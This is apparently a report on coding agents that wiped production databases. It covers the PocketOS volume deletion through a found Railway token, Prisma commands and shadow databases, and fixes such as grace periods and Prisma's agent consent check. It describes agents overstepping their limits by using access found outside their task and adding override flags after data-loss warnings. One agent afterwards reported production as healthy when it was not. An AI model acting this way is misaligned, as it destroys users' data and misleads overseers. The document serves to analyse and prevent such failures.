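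The obvious remedies bring back part of the original problem. Cornelißen advises using a variable such as `$DB_URL` in commands instead of the password. That keeps the password out of the file, but the saved rule then approves the command for whichever database the variable points to when the command runs. He also suggests approving patterns, such as every command starting with `npm run`. In the tea shop's project, that pattern would include `npm run db:reset`.

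### More authority than the task needs

In the case Salomon and colleagues describe, the two agents that dropped scratch tables on production did no harm. Reviewers compared the agents' settings and session records with the database's logs and found that the commands matched the work the developers wanted. The company didn't treat either agent's actions as a security incident.

The three researchers argue that the company still had a weakness, a gap between mandate and authority. The mandate is what the agent is supposed to do, judged from the user's instructions, work tickets, company policy and any agreed exceptions. The effective authority is everything the agent can cause with its tools, credentials and network access, within the enforced limits. In this case the mandate covered some debugging and two temporary tables, but the agent's authority extended to every table the login could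 drop.

They call a lasting gap of this kind an "agentic posture vulnerability" and define it by four conditions. The setup must outlast any single event, and it must apply to tasks that people expect the agent to do. The agent must be able to cause a consequential effect. That effect must exceed the agent's mandate, lack a check that it should have had, or be impossible to trace properly afterwards.

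Salomon and colleagues look at the setup rather than the command because an agent chooses its commands afresh for each task. A security team might respond to the scratch tables by adding an alert for `DROP TABLE`. The next agent with the same login might run a migration or delete rows instead, and the alert would not fire. They therefore want the team to keep the problem on record until somebody narrows the access, adds the missing check or formally accepts the risk. In this case, closing the record would mean retesting each developer's setup and confirming that production rejects the command or requires separate approval.

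Salomon and colleagues' definition could be criticized for making a vulnerability of every engineer who holds a production password, though it excludes cases where a reliable block stands in the way. They don't claim to have found a new kind of risk. Applying the definition takes judgment, because it includes no score and two reviewers could easily disagree about which checks a task "should" have. The researchers also offer no figures on how often such access ends in a loss.

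Wisp's .env file supports the basic argument well, however. After the debugging session it sat unused in a forgotten folder, so a review of incidents would have found none. The file gave the same access the day before the wipe as it did on the day itself. The only change was that an agent now had a task that seemed to require looking at production. If the developer wanted only an inspection, which is how the agent described its work, then the agent had been asked only to read data but had access that let it destroy data.

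### Why people leave the access in place

Small projects often start with one database. While nobody uses the app, there is nothing to protect. When the first customer signs up, that database becomes the production database. The password and the file locations don't change, so an agent with full access to the prototype keeps that access in production. The tea shop's `.env` came about this way, and its setting was correct when she wrote it.

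In other cases, a programmer deliberately fetches the production login to investigate a fault that appears only with live data. Removing that access afterwards is a separate chore with no visible benefit, as at Wisp.

Convenience also explains why developers remove the checks. The developers in the scratch-table case had turned off approvals, which was right for their purposes because both commands did what they wanted. But a setup like that works well until it fails, so good results are not evidence that the login's access is narrow enough.

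People who keep permission prompts on may not read them. A programmer writing for ironPeak describes glancing at each request for half a second before hitting "allow". The programmer noticed only later that a commit to the repository had included the settings file, which contained the approved commands and their secrets. This account fits the high approval rates Anthropic has measured.

Users faced with so many prompts naturally choose "don't ask again", and the stored commands build up with use. Cornelißen reports that in Apiiro's data, one in ten settings files larger than 8 KB contained a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. More prompts would probably make this worse. Salomon and colleagues warn that badly placed approvals turn into "click-through theater", and would reserve them for points where a command can do serious damage.

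## Access tokens that are valid in every environment

The login in Wisp's forgotten .env file gave access to one database, but an access token from a hosting company can give control of every server, disk and database a customer rents there, in any environment.

### Which actions, and where

A token's scope has two parts: the actions it allows and the environments where it allows them. Suppose the tea shop's programmer rents both staging and production from one hosting company and needs a token for a script that manages the shop's web addresses. Depending on how the company designs its tokens, she might get any of these:

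| | Valid in staging only | Valid in staging and production |
|---|---|---|
| **Web addresses only** | Could break the staging site's address | Could take the shop's address offline |
| **Every action** | Could delete the staging database | Could delete the live database |

The script runs the same with either token in the right-hand column, so she won't learn from daily use that one of them can also delete the live database.

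A separate staging database with its own password doesn't remove this danger, because the live database is stored on a disk that the hosting company manages, and anyone with a broad enough token can ask the company to delete it. The company checks the token but doesn't require the database password.

### How Railway divides access

Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, organizes its customers' services into workspaces. A workspace contains projects, and a project contains environments such as staging and production. Railway's *Public API* lists three kinds of API token, which programs use to send requests to Railway. Railway also supports OAuth, which lets a user sign in through the browser and approve access for an outside app.

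| Token | Where it works | What it allows there |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can reach, in all workspaces | Anything the user may do |
| Workspace | Every project in one workspace | No choice of actions |
| Project | One environment of one project | No choice of actions |
| OAuth | The workspaces or projects the user selects | The level the user approves: viewer, member or admin |

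Customers can choose where each of the three API tokens works, but not which actions it allows. A writer for The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, went through the steps for creating a project token and found no permission settings. The writer concluded that a token made for changing production's web addresses could also delete production's disks. That is probably right, but the article doesn't report an attempted deletion, and a Railway user called pascal had earlier found that some queries don't work with project tokens.

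Users can easily create the broadest kind of token by accident. A user who leaves the workspace field blank gets an account token, which jjao calls "slightly unintuitive" in the forum thread *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*. Some commands in Railway's command-line tool, such as `railway list`, need an account or workspace token, according to an automated reply to veveeavatar's *My manus ai cannot use my railway token to config*. When Railway (2026) introduced its OAuth sign-in in January, it acknowledged that people connecting other platforms had previously needed to pick the right scope and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions."

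### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account on X on Saturday, April 25, 2026. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* puts the deletion on "yesterday afternoon", which was Friday, April 24. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, gives the same date. Crane describes these steps:

1. An agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. It ran in Cursor, a coding tool made by the company Anysphere, and used Claude Opus 4.6, which Crane calls Anthropic's flagship model.
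2. The agent encountered a credential mismatch. Crane doesn't explain further, but the phrase usually means that a login differs from the one a system expects.
3. The agent looked for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses with Railway's command-line tool.
4. Using `curl`, a program that sends web requests, the agent asked Railway to delete a volume, the disk on which a database keeps its files.
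5. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The whole thing took nine seconds.
6. The volume's backups disappeared along with it.

Apart from the token and Railway's address, the request contained little more than this:

```
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

The command identifies the volume by a string of letters and digits and names no environment, so a person asked to approve it couldn't have told from the text whether it would delete staging data or live data.

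Railway confirmed the central steps in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Abdelwahab wrote for the company that the agent had found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The token had account scope, the widest Railway offers. Crane is the only source for the token's original purpose, the unrelated file, the staging task and the nine seconds.

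The evidence about the agent's reasons is weaker. When Crane asked the agent afterwards why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had wanted to fix the credential mismatch, had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume's ID. It also listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession "on the record". The Daily WTF objects that a model can list the rules because they are in the text it is working from, so the answer deserves the same caution as the Replit agent's replies to Lemkin. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent deleted the volume to fix something unrelated, but Railway received only the request, so this explanation presumably came from Crane's post.

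Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how the agent got the volume's ID. If staging and production shared that volume, PocketOS's staging data was never separate from its production data. If each had its own volume, the agent used the wrong ID. In either case, a token without permissions in production would have stopped the agent.

### Two days without recent records

Crane alerted Railway on X within ten minutes. Crane says Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

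PocketOS had meanwhile restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the records of Stripe, which processed their payments. Businesses that had joined PocketOS after that backup was made no longer had accounts in its database, though Stripe was still billing them.

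Crane wrote the post 30 hours after the deletion, when the recent data was still missing, so the 30 hours of chaos described in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) do not cover the whole outage. According to Leib, Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces the announcement with Monday's date, possibly because of a difference in time zones. PocketOS was therefore without its recent records for about two days.

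Cooper told ABC News that Railway restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, and Crane now praised Cooper for acting fast. That direct contact came long after the first exchange on X. Crane's original post is also inconsistent about Cooper, since Crane quotes his early reply but later complains that he hasn't responded publicly.

Railway says it keeps both the backups that customers schedule and "disaster backups", which it stores offsite for every customer in case a data center fails. Neither Cooper nor Abdelwahab makes clear which kind saved PocketOS. Abdelwahab says the scheduled backups looked unavailable in Railway's customer dashboard because the old part of the API that the agent used also deleted the records of the volume's backups. If Railway had an offsite copy all along, it is unclear why it couldn't give Crane an answer on Saturday.

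### Crane's case against Cursor

Crane accused Cursor of advertising protection that it didn't provide. In its documentation, Cursor promised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from altering or destroying production. PocketOS had also written safety rules into its project configuration and was paying for the model Crane considered the best available. He also cited an earlier failure, in which an agent deleted files and shut down running programs even though the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING." A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug after that incident, in December 2025.

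ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it reported the recovery.

The Daily WTF reads Cursor's promise more narrowly. In its account of the documentation, Cursor blocks unsafe operations by its own tools. For another company's tools, connected through MCP, Cursor only asks the user to approve each action, and the user can turn off these requests by adding the tool to an allowlist. This doesn't settle Crane's complaint, because the PocketOS agent sent its request with `curl`, not through an MCP tool. Whether Cursor should have stopped and asked depends on PocketOS's approval settings, which Crane's post doesn't describe.

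### Crane's case against Railway

Crane thought Railway's failures were arguably worse than Cursor's because they affected every customer with live data on Railway. He wrote that customers couldn't limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", with an administrator's full powers.

He was right about operations but wrong about environments, since Railway already offered project tokens. Abdelwahab pointed this out but conceded that Railway hadn't made the choice of token obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

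A project token for staging would have saved PocketOS's database. But PocketOS wanted a token to manage web addresses for its customers, presumably in production, and a project token for production could probably have deleted the production volume too. If so, even the narrowest API token Railway had for this job would have protected PocketOS's other projects but not this database.

Crane also wanted Railway to require confirmation of destructive requests that an agent couldn't give by itself, such as typing the volume's name or approving a text message. The Daily WTF and several commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, answered that programs use an API without a person present, and that cloud providers rarely build such checks into their APIs. Typing the name wouldn't meet Crane's requirement, because an agent can do that too. Approving a text message would, but it would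 also hold up every legitimate script that deletes old volumes overnight. Delaying the deletion solves both problems, since the script can finish and the owner still has time to stop it.

Crane's last major complaint was that Railway was promoting a new MCP server for agents, built on the same permission system. Abdelwahab presents the server as the safer option. The user signs in through the browser, selects the workspaces and projects to share, and leaves no token on the disk. The agent gets short-lived access and a fixed set of tools, so Abdelwahab says "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue." That claim is too strong, because the tools limit only what an agent does through them. An agent that also has a command line and a forgotten account token can still send requests directly, as the one at PocketOS did.

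### The case against PocketOS

Many readers blamed Crane. The Daily WTF agreed that Railway should offer finer permissions and shouldn't delete a volume's backups along with the volume, but it also called the incident a PocketOS failure. PocketOS had left a powerful key where an agent could find it, kept both its live data and its recent backups with one provider, and missed a warning about those backups in Railway's documentation. The Daily WTF inferred from the three-month-old backup that PocketOS had once made copies outside Railway's volume system and then stopped. That seems likely, though Crane doesn't say where the backup came from.

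A Hacker News commenter quoted a notice on PocketOS's website that attributed the outage to "an infrastructure incident at one of our service providers". The commenter said this was wrong because PocketOS's own agent had sent the request.

When critics said Crane had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," Information Age reports. He probably didn't intend to give the agent access, but the token was in a file it could read. In Salomon and colleagues' terms, the token was outside the agent's mandate but within its effective authority.

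Some of the criticism goes beyond the evidence. The Daily WTF assumes that PocketOS kept the token in source control, the shared, versioned store of its code. Crane says only that the token was in a file, and Railway says only that it was on the user's machine.

### What Railway changed

Railway had already built the safeguard that would have helped most, but only for deletions in the dashboard. In August 2025, it introduced a 48-hour grace period in which customers could restore a deleted volume, and one of the reasons it gave was that a customer might have "selected the wrong environment" (Railway, 2025). A request to the API still deleted the volume at once, as a reply to sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms.

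Human users therefore had a two-day grace period to undo a mistake, but it didn't apply to API requests from programs. Within a week of the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the grace period to API requests (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). It also began delaying the deletion of the volume's backups.

| | At the time of the deletion | After Railway's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a volume in the dashboard | Reversible for 48 hours | Reversible for 48 hours |
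| Deleting a volume through the API | Immediate | Reversible for 48 hours |
| Backups of a volume deleted through the API | Vanished from the dashboard at once | Deletion delayed |
| Wiping a volume | Deleted all its backups | Deletes all its backups |
| Choice of actions for API tokens | None | None |

The delay helps only if somebody notices in time. Crane noticed within minutes, but if an agent deletes a little-used database at 5 p.m. on a Friday and its owner returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed and the grace period is over.

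The delay also applies to deleting a volume but not to wiping it, which empties the volume without removing it. Two weeks after the PocketOS deletion, a customer accidentally replaced a production volume and asked for help in muckenhammer-create's *Production Data Loss* (2026). According to the reply, the customer could restore the old volume within 48 hours if it had been deleted. The reply gave no such option for a wiped volume, and it added that customers have to turn on scheduled backups for each service themselves.

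### Backups that disappear with the volume

Railway's *Backups* still warns that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Crane took an earlier version of this warning to mean that Railway stored the backups inside the volume, but The Daily WTF doubted this. Railway describes the backups as copy-on-write, which normally means that a backup shares unchanged data with the volume instead of copying all of it, so frequent backups are quick and take little storage. Crane's practical complaint was sound wherever the files are, because one command could delete the volume and every scheduled backup he could see.

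Before the PocketOS deletion, a user named tlonny raised this risk in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. tlonny often wiped test volumes and feared accidentally wiping production, which would delete the backups too. Another user replied that there seemed to be no protection against this.

Railway now explains in its guide to PostgreSQL backups that these backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against the loss of the volume. For that, it recommends a logical dump, a file of the database's contents that the customer can store elsewhere. The tea shop's programmer can use yesterday's backup to recover from a bad release that sets every price to zero, but she needs the dump if an agent wipes the volume. In May 2026, Railway also released point-in-time recovery for PostgreSQL, which returns a database to a chosen moment.

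Google Cloud handles backups differently for one of its storage services, NetApp Volumes. Its *About backups* page describes copies in a separate "backup vault", from which a customer can restore data to a new volume after losing the old one. But Railway's arrangement isn't unique. According to a commenter on Hacker News, Amazon's managed database service also deletes its automatic snapshots when a customer deletes the database, and keeps only those the customer made by hand.

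### Tokens after the incident

Railway has changed its API tokens much less than how it handles deletions. Abdelwahab promised to review how customers choose a token, and the documentation now explains what each kind can access. Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to a workspace administrator's access and to use a project token when a program needs only one project. Customers still can't create an API token limited to managing web addresses.

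OAuth comes closer to limiting actions, because the user approves a level of access as well as a workspace or project. Railway's instructions for agents list viewer, member and admin levels for both workspaces and projects. The access tokens expire after an hour, so one copied into a file soon stops working. But these levels are broad roles, and none is limited to web addresses.

The same instructions tell agents to pick the narrowest token that does the job. But for a coding agent on the user's own computer, Railway recommends its command-line tool, which saves the user's login on that computer. This avoids leaving an account token in a project folder, but an agent using the login can manage both staging and production if the user can.

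Cloudflare runs websites and applications on its own network. To create a token for its Flagship service, a customer first selects a permission to evaluate, read or write. The customer can then make the token valid for the whole account or a single app, set an expiry date, and restrict the internet addresses from which it works. A program that only needs to look up information can have a read token, and Cloudflare will reject any change attempted with it, regardless of which environment the agent believes it is in.

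If Railway had designed its tokens like Cloudflare's, PocketOS could have created one that only managed web addresses. An agent that found that token might have taken a customer's site offline, but it couldn't have used it to delete the database. Cloudflare's design still relies on customers to restrict their tokens. A customer in a hurry can create a token with write access to the entire account and no expiry date, then leave it in a file.

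## Database commands that assume the database is disposable

An agent can destroy a live database with just a database password and a command meant for test data, even without a hosting company's token. Programmers rebuild their test databases many times a day, so their tools include commands that wipe a database in one step. Such a command reads the address from the project's settings and carries out the same steps on whatever database is at that address.

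### Migrations and the shortcuts around them

Suppose the tea shop's programmer wants every order to record a gift message. She needs to add a column to the table of orders without disturbing the 40,000 orders in the live database. She writes a migration, a file with the command that adds the column, and tries it on the test database and on staging. The release system then runs the same file on the live database. A small table in each database lists the migrations already run there, so each one runs only once per database.

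Writing a migration for every experiment is slow while she is still deciding what the column should hold. Prisma, the database tool in the Wisp case, therefore offers shortcuts next to the careful route. In versions up to 7, the main commands were these:

| Prisma command | Purpose | Effect on a live database |
|---|---|---|
| `migrate deploy` | Apply new migrations | Makes only the changes written in the migrations |
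| `db push` | Make the database match the code, without a migration | Can remove tables and columns that the code doesn't define |
| `migrate reset` | Start again from nothing | Deletes all the data |
| `migrate diff` | Compare two database structures | None, unless somebody enters the live address as the shadow database |

Prisma's *reset* lists what a reset does:

1. It deletes the database, or only its contents if the server doesn't permit more.
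2. It creates an empty database with the same name.
3. It applies all the migrations.
4. It runs the seed scripts, which load sample data.

On the tea shop's live database, this would produce a working site with thirty invented orders. Prisma's documentation restricts the command to development environments, but only by convention. The reset takes the database address from the project's configuration, and none of its four steps depends on whether the data matters. Other frameworks have equivalents, such as `migrate:fresh` in Laravel and `flush` in Django, both on a list of dangerous commands in cc-safe-setup, a set of safety add-ons for Claude Code.

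A push is less drastic. The tool reads the database's schema (its tables, columns and the links between them), compares it with the schema in the code, and changes the database to match. According to Prisma's *Prototyping your schema*, `db push` stops with an error if it detects that the changes could cause data loss, but it can't show the planned changes in advance. Prisma recommends it mainly for local experiments. Drizzle, the maker of a rival tool, says that dozens of teams and solo developers use its push command as their main way of changing production databases. An agent that pushes to a live database is therefore not always misusing the tool.

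By default, Drizzle's `push` command manages every table in the database, including any that another program created. In the forum thread *drizzle-kit push tells me it found data-loss statements*, a developer didn't understand why the command would delete tables they wanted to keep.

Test suites also often assume that the database is disposable. The AI Incident Database lists a case in which an agent ran a project's tests and then a clean-up command, `TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE`, which empties the users table and every table that refers to it. The project's test database setting contained the live database's address.

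### Error messages that name the override

A person who runs a destructive command in a terminal usually has to type "y" to confirm it. Agents often run commands with no one at the keyboard to confirm them. The tool then stops with an error message that includes instructions for skipping the confirmation.

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post for Prisma's blog, quotes two of these messages. One reads, "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings." The other recommends the `--force` flag in the same way. A flag is an option added to the end of a command. To an agent trying to get a command to succeed, this text looks like any other error message with a suggested fix. The agent may have correctly added a missing option or installed a missing package in response to an error in the same session. The tool's developers wrote the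 message for somebody who would stop to consider whether the data mattered.

Madden compares `--accept-data-loss` to a blank check because it accepts whatever the push deletes, including data not mentioned in the warning that prompted the flag's use. Prisma's *push* lists a stronger option, `--force-reset`, which resets the whole database before the push.

Prisma's instructions have led users from a small schema change to a full database reset. In its guide to prototyping, the reader adds a required field to a table that already contains rows. The push fails because the old rows have no value for the new field. The guide mentions that a default value would solve this, but its next step is `migrate reset`. If the tea shop's programmer makes the gift message a required field and an agent follows the guide with the live database's address configured, the shop loses every order.

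Pushing can also cause trouble later because it creates no migration. The next time the programmer runs `migrate dev`, which writes new migrations, Prisma detects drift, a mismatch between the database and its recorded history. Older versions then proposed a reset. According to Madden, Prisma dropped this prompt in version 6.5, though the guide for version 7 still shows it.

People follow such suggestions too. In *URGENT*, Bila (2025) was adding a migration for medical residencies when the drift warning appeared. Prisma suggested a reset and warned that all data would be lost. Bila ran the reset on production by mistake and lost more than 180 research protocols. Madden gives no figures for the claim that agents often disregard warnings, and Bila's case suggests that humans would not always stop either.

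An agent may also propose a reset when the database isn't at fault. In the Cursor forum thread *Agent decides (again) to wipe entire DB*, a user posted an agent's explanation of why it had chosen a reset. The code had been sending ordinary text to fields that expected a specific type of identifier, and a small code change would have fixed the bug. The agent wrote this explanation after the user objected, so it is better evidence about the bug than about the agent's reasons.

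### The 87 tables

In the largest reported loss from a forced push, described by Madden, a user asked an agent to change one field. The agent proceeded despite a warning. The project's .env file pointed at production, and the command dropped 87 tables. Madden adds that "nothing in the tool knew or checked" which database it was.

Madden cites a report in Claude Code's public issue tracker but doesn't name the database tool, give the exact command or say whether anyone recovered the data. Prisma was also promoting a new version as the remedy for such accidents. The case shows how a warning can fail, but it is much less well documented than the deletion at Wisp.

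A change to one field can delete 87 tables in at least two ways. The agent may have used an option such as `--force-reset`, which empties the database before applying the change and is a much larger operation than the task needed. Or it may have run an ordinary push and accepted the data loss. In that case, the tables were probably missing from the schema in the code, so the tool removed them, and the agent may never have read the tool's comparison of the schema with the database. If the .env file had contained a test address, either command would have destroyed only test data.

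### How the shadow database works

The names of push and reset commands suggest that they change the database, but Prisma up to version 7 could also wipe a database while planning a change.

Each migration describes a change, so no single file shows the structure that all of them produce together. To work it out, Prisma runs them from the beginning in the disposable shadow database and looks at the result. Prisma's *About the shadow database* describes the procedure for `migrate dev`:

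1. Prisma creates an empty shadow database, or empties the one whose address the user has supplied.
2. It runs the project's existing migrations there.
3. It reads the structure that they produce.
4. It compares this structure with the development database and reports any drift.
5. If there is no drift, it compares the structure with the schema in the code and writes the new migration.
6. It deletes the shadow database if it created it. A database that the user supplied stays, and Prisma empties it again on the next run.

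On the programmer's own computer, Prisma creates and deletes the shadow database automatically. Some hosting companies don't let customers create and delete databases by command, so their customers have to set up a second database by hand and enter its address. Prisma then empties whatever database is at that address, without a confirmation prompt, because a shadow database is supposed to contain nothing of value. The documentation warns against using the main database's address for the shadow database, since this "might delete all the data in your database."

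Some published advice contradicts the warning. Playbooks' *supabase-prisma-database-management*, an instruction file that developers can give to their agents, says that Supabase's free tier "allows using the same database for shadow" and recommends a separate shadow database only for production. That advice becomes dangerous once a prototype's only database holds customer data. Nothing indicates that any agent in the known cases had read this file.

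The `migrate diff` command uses a shadow database when one side of the comparison is the migrations folder. Prisma introduced the command in version 3.9 for troubleshooting failed migrations and finding differences between environments, so someone investigating a production fault would have good reason to run it with the live database's address. Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* points out that the word "diff" implies a comparison. The command does perform a comparison when the live address is in the correct option.

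### The Supabase reset of July 2026

Less than three weeks after Wisp published its account, another developer lost a database to the same command. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the loss to July 28. The developer wrote on Reddit that it happened within ten minutes of first trying Claude Code, and that weaker models had helped build the same project without ever wiping the database.

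*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. A developer who was reworking a website's comparison pages connected Claude Opus 5, in a mode called Ultracode, directly to the live Supabase database and let it explore the code, run commands and repair problems with the schema and content on its own. The agent wrote some temporary files and ran several Prisma commands, including `migrate diff` with the live database's address after `--shadow-database-url`.

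Prisma emptied all 22 tables in the live database and began rebuilding it from the project's migrations folder. The reset deleted almost 130 records about software tools, 21 comparison setups, and the site's users, reviews and likes. The folder was out of date and had no migrations for two tables, BlogPost and ApiKey, so the rebuild left them out.

The agent destroyed this data with `migrate diff`, a planning command. It was still working out what a migration would have to change, so nobody needed to approve a migration. cc-safe-setup offers an add-on for Claude Code that guards against database wipes. The add-on's list of blocked commands includes `migrate reset`, forced resets, `DROP TABLE` and `TRUNCATE`, but not `migrate diff`. A person reading approval prompts could easily overlook `migrate diff` too.

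Antipov writes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment, but the command shows only that it entered the address of the live database where that of a disposable one belonged. The agent may have misjudged the database, or it may have known that the database was live and misunderstood the option, as the agent at Wisp seems to have done. Wisp's agent afterwards reported that production was healthy, while the one on the Supabase project stopped within minutes, said that it had destroyed the database and took the blame. The data was already gone by then, but the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content of the site, a personal project, from backups and other copies.

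Several Railway customers made the same mistake, and none of their posts mentions an agent. *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command* (bushmasterhtps, 2026) describes the loss in May of about nine months of a department's task records. yura250292 reported an emptied production database two weeks later. *Production PostgreSQL data wiped* (yousefnijim, 2026) describes a July incident that left all 37 tables in place but empty. *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* (azarapersi) reports the loss of a live business's data. These cases suggest that the option's design misleads people as well as models, though the posts can't show how often either makes the mistake.

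None of the four had a usable backup, and Railway told each that it doesn't restore data lost through a user's own actions. The 48-hour grace period that Railway had extended after the PocketOS deletion didn't apply, because nobody had deleted a volume. The disks were intact and the databases were running normally, but without the old data.

### Three ways to test the database first

All these commands trust the address they receive. Toolmakers have tried three ways of adding a check, and they would have had different effects on the two agent cases:

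| Safeguard | What it relies on | The 87 dropped tables | The Supabase reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rails's stored label | The database's own record of its environment | Stopped at first, but the error names an override | Stopped, if the check covered the shadow database |
| Prisma 6.15's agent check | Recognizing that an agent is running the command | Stopped only if it was a Prisma command that the check covers | Probably not stopped |
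| Prisma 8 | A version marker, and no reset or shadow database | Probably stopped, unless the agent accepted a list of deletions | Stopped |

The entries for Rails imagine its method built into the tools that the agents used, since Rails has no shadow database.

### Rails's label

Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, has had such a check since version 5. According to BigBinary, customers of the hosting company Heroku copied their production settings to their own computers to investigate faults, then ran a command that wiped the production database. This happened often enough that Richard Schneeman of Heroku proposed a safeguard.

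When a developer first migrates a database, Ruby on Rails stores the name of the current environment in a table inside that database. Rails checks this name before running a destructive task. It stops the task if the name is on a list of protected environments, which by default contains only "production", or if the name differs from the environment in which the developer is working.

Another programmer suggested comparing the connection settings with those listed for production, which would avoid the extra table. Schneeman wanted developers to be safer "even when you're not being careful," and objected in the thread *Alternative proposal to prevent destructive actions on production databases* that people copy production settings into their development configuration, which the comparison would not detect. A label stored in the database stays correct whichever .env file is used to connect to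 it.

If the tool in the 87-table case had read such a label, it would have refused the first attempt. But Rails's error message includes the variable that turns the check off, `DISABLE_DATABASE_ENVIRONMENT_CHECK=1`, and an agent that had just added one override after reading an error message might well add another. The message does at least contain the word "production", which a warning about data loss does not. In the Supabase case, a label would have helped only if Prisma had read it from the shadow database, since that was the database it was about to empty.

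The label can also be wrong. A developer who sets up the live database from a laptop in development mode labels it "development", and small projects often begin this way. A copy of the production database keeps the label "production" when someone loads it into development. Hashrocket's *Rails 5 saves environment in the DB* recommends `rails db:environment:set` to clear the resulting error. A developer who gets used to running that command could relabel the live database.

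The check also covers only Rails's own database tasks. The Ruby Toolbox's *RailsDbGuard* explains that the check doesn't prevent deletions from the application's code, console or tests. The RailsDbGuard add-on covers these cases by refusing any connection to a protected database from another environment. By 2025, its latest release was more than three years old.

### Prisma's check for agents

Since version 6.15, released a month after the Replit deletion, Prisma's command-line tool has tried to detect when an agent is running it (Prisma, 2025). The release notes list Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Cursor, Aider and Replit. If one of them runs `migrate reset --force`, the command fails with an error such as "Prisma Migrate detected that it was invoked by Cursor", followed by instructions for the agent to explain the action to the user, warn that the data can't be recovered, establish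 whether the database is for development or production, and ask for consent.

This error message makes better use of the agent's tendency to follow error text, since the suggested next step is to ask a human. After the user agrees, the agent sets the variable `PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION` and runs the command again, but Prisma has no separate way to confirm that anybody consented. It also doesn't check which environment the database belongs to, so the user may approve the command under the same mistaken belief as the agent. The consent check applies equally to test databases, so a developer who resets one several times a day will soon agree out of habit.

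It isn't clear that the check would have prevented the loss of the 87 tables. The tool involved may not have been Prisma. Prisma's release notes give only the forced reset as an example, and Madden says the check covers "the most destructive commands". The Supabase reset happened eleven months after the release, in Claude Code, which the check recognizes. Nobody has reported which version of Prisma the project used, but `migrate diff` isn't among the commands that Prisma says it blocks.

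### What Prisma 8 removes

Madden argues that tools are more to blame for these losses than agents are, and that better warnings won't prevent them. Prisma 8 therefore has no reset command and no shadow database. The claims about Prisma 8 come from the company that makes it, and Madden reports no tests with agents.

Prisma 8 plans a migration by comparing the old and new versions of the schema in the code, which it calls a contract, without connecting to any database. The agent in the Supabase case could not have made its mistake with this command, regardless of how well it read warnings, because there would have been no shadow database address to fill in.

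The 87-table case is harder to judge. Prisma 8 replaces the push with `db update`, which stops before destroying data and lists each operation that would destroy it. Adding `-y` accepts only the listed operations. If the 87 tables were in the contract, a change to one field wouldn't affect them. If they weren't, the update might list all 87 for deletion, and an agent could still add `-y`. The agent would at least have received the list, which the older flag didn't require.

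Prisma 8 stores a marker in each database that records which version of the contract the database matches. Every migration specifies a starting version and a resulting version, and it won't run unless the database's marker matches the starting version. Madden lists using the wrong .env file among the mistakes this check stops, but the check catches it only when the intended database and the one the file points to are at different versions.

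Just after a release, the tea shop's test and live databases normally have the same version, because environments are meant to be kept alike. Suppose the programmer then tells an agent to try removing the column for gift messages on the test database. If the .env file contains the live address, the marker matches, the migration runs, and the shop loses every message its customers wrote. The plan would have called the operation "destructive", but that word describes only the change. Unlike the marker, which shows whether a migration fits a database, Rails's label records which environment the database belongs to.

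Older projects may also have to wait for these protections, because Prisma 8 still lacks some features of version 7. An agent with the production database's password can also bypass Prisma by connecting to the database directly and running any command the login allows. Madden concedes that no tool can prevent this, and Prisma plans a remote service that would run migrations without giving the agent the password.

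## Shared infrastructure and missing staging tiers

Besides a database, a website relies on a server, the private network around it, and often a load balancer that spreads visitors over several servers. Many teams create and delete these with HashiCorp's Terraform. Prisma finds its target through a database address, while Terraform uses its own state file. If somebody swaps that file, a command meant to clean up test systems can delete production instead.

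### Plan, apply and destroy

Suppose the tea shop's programmer manages her systems with Terraform. She writes a configuration that describes what should exist, in this case one network, one server and one database. Each of these is a "resource" in Terraform's terminology. Terraform compares the configuration with what already exists and works out the steps for building them, so she doesn't have to write those steps.

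To make the comparison, Terraform has to match her description to the real database. She calls it `database`, but her hosting company uses an identifier such as `db-103`. The state file links the two. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes had no state file and relied on tags attached to the real resources, but not every resource or hosting company supports tags.

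Three commands do most of the work, as HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* describes them:

- `terraform plan` looks up the real resources listed in the state file, compares them with the description, and lists the changes that would make the two match. It changes nothing.
- `terraform apply` makes a new plan, asks for confirmation and carries it out. The user can tell it to skip the confirmation.
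- `terraform destroy` deletes every resource that the state file lists, also after asking.

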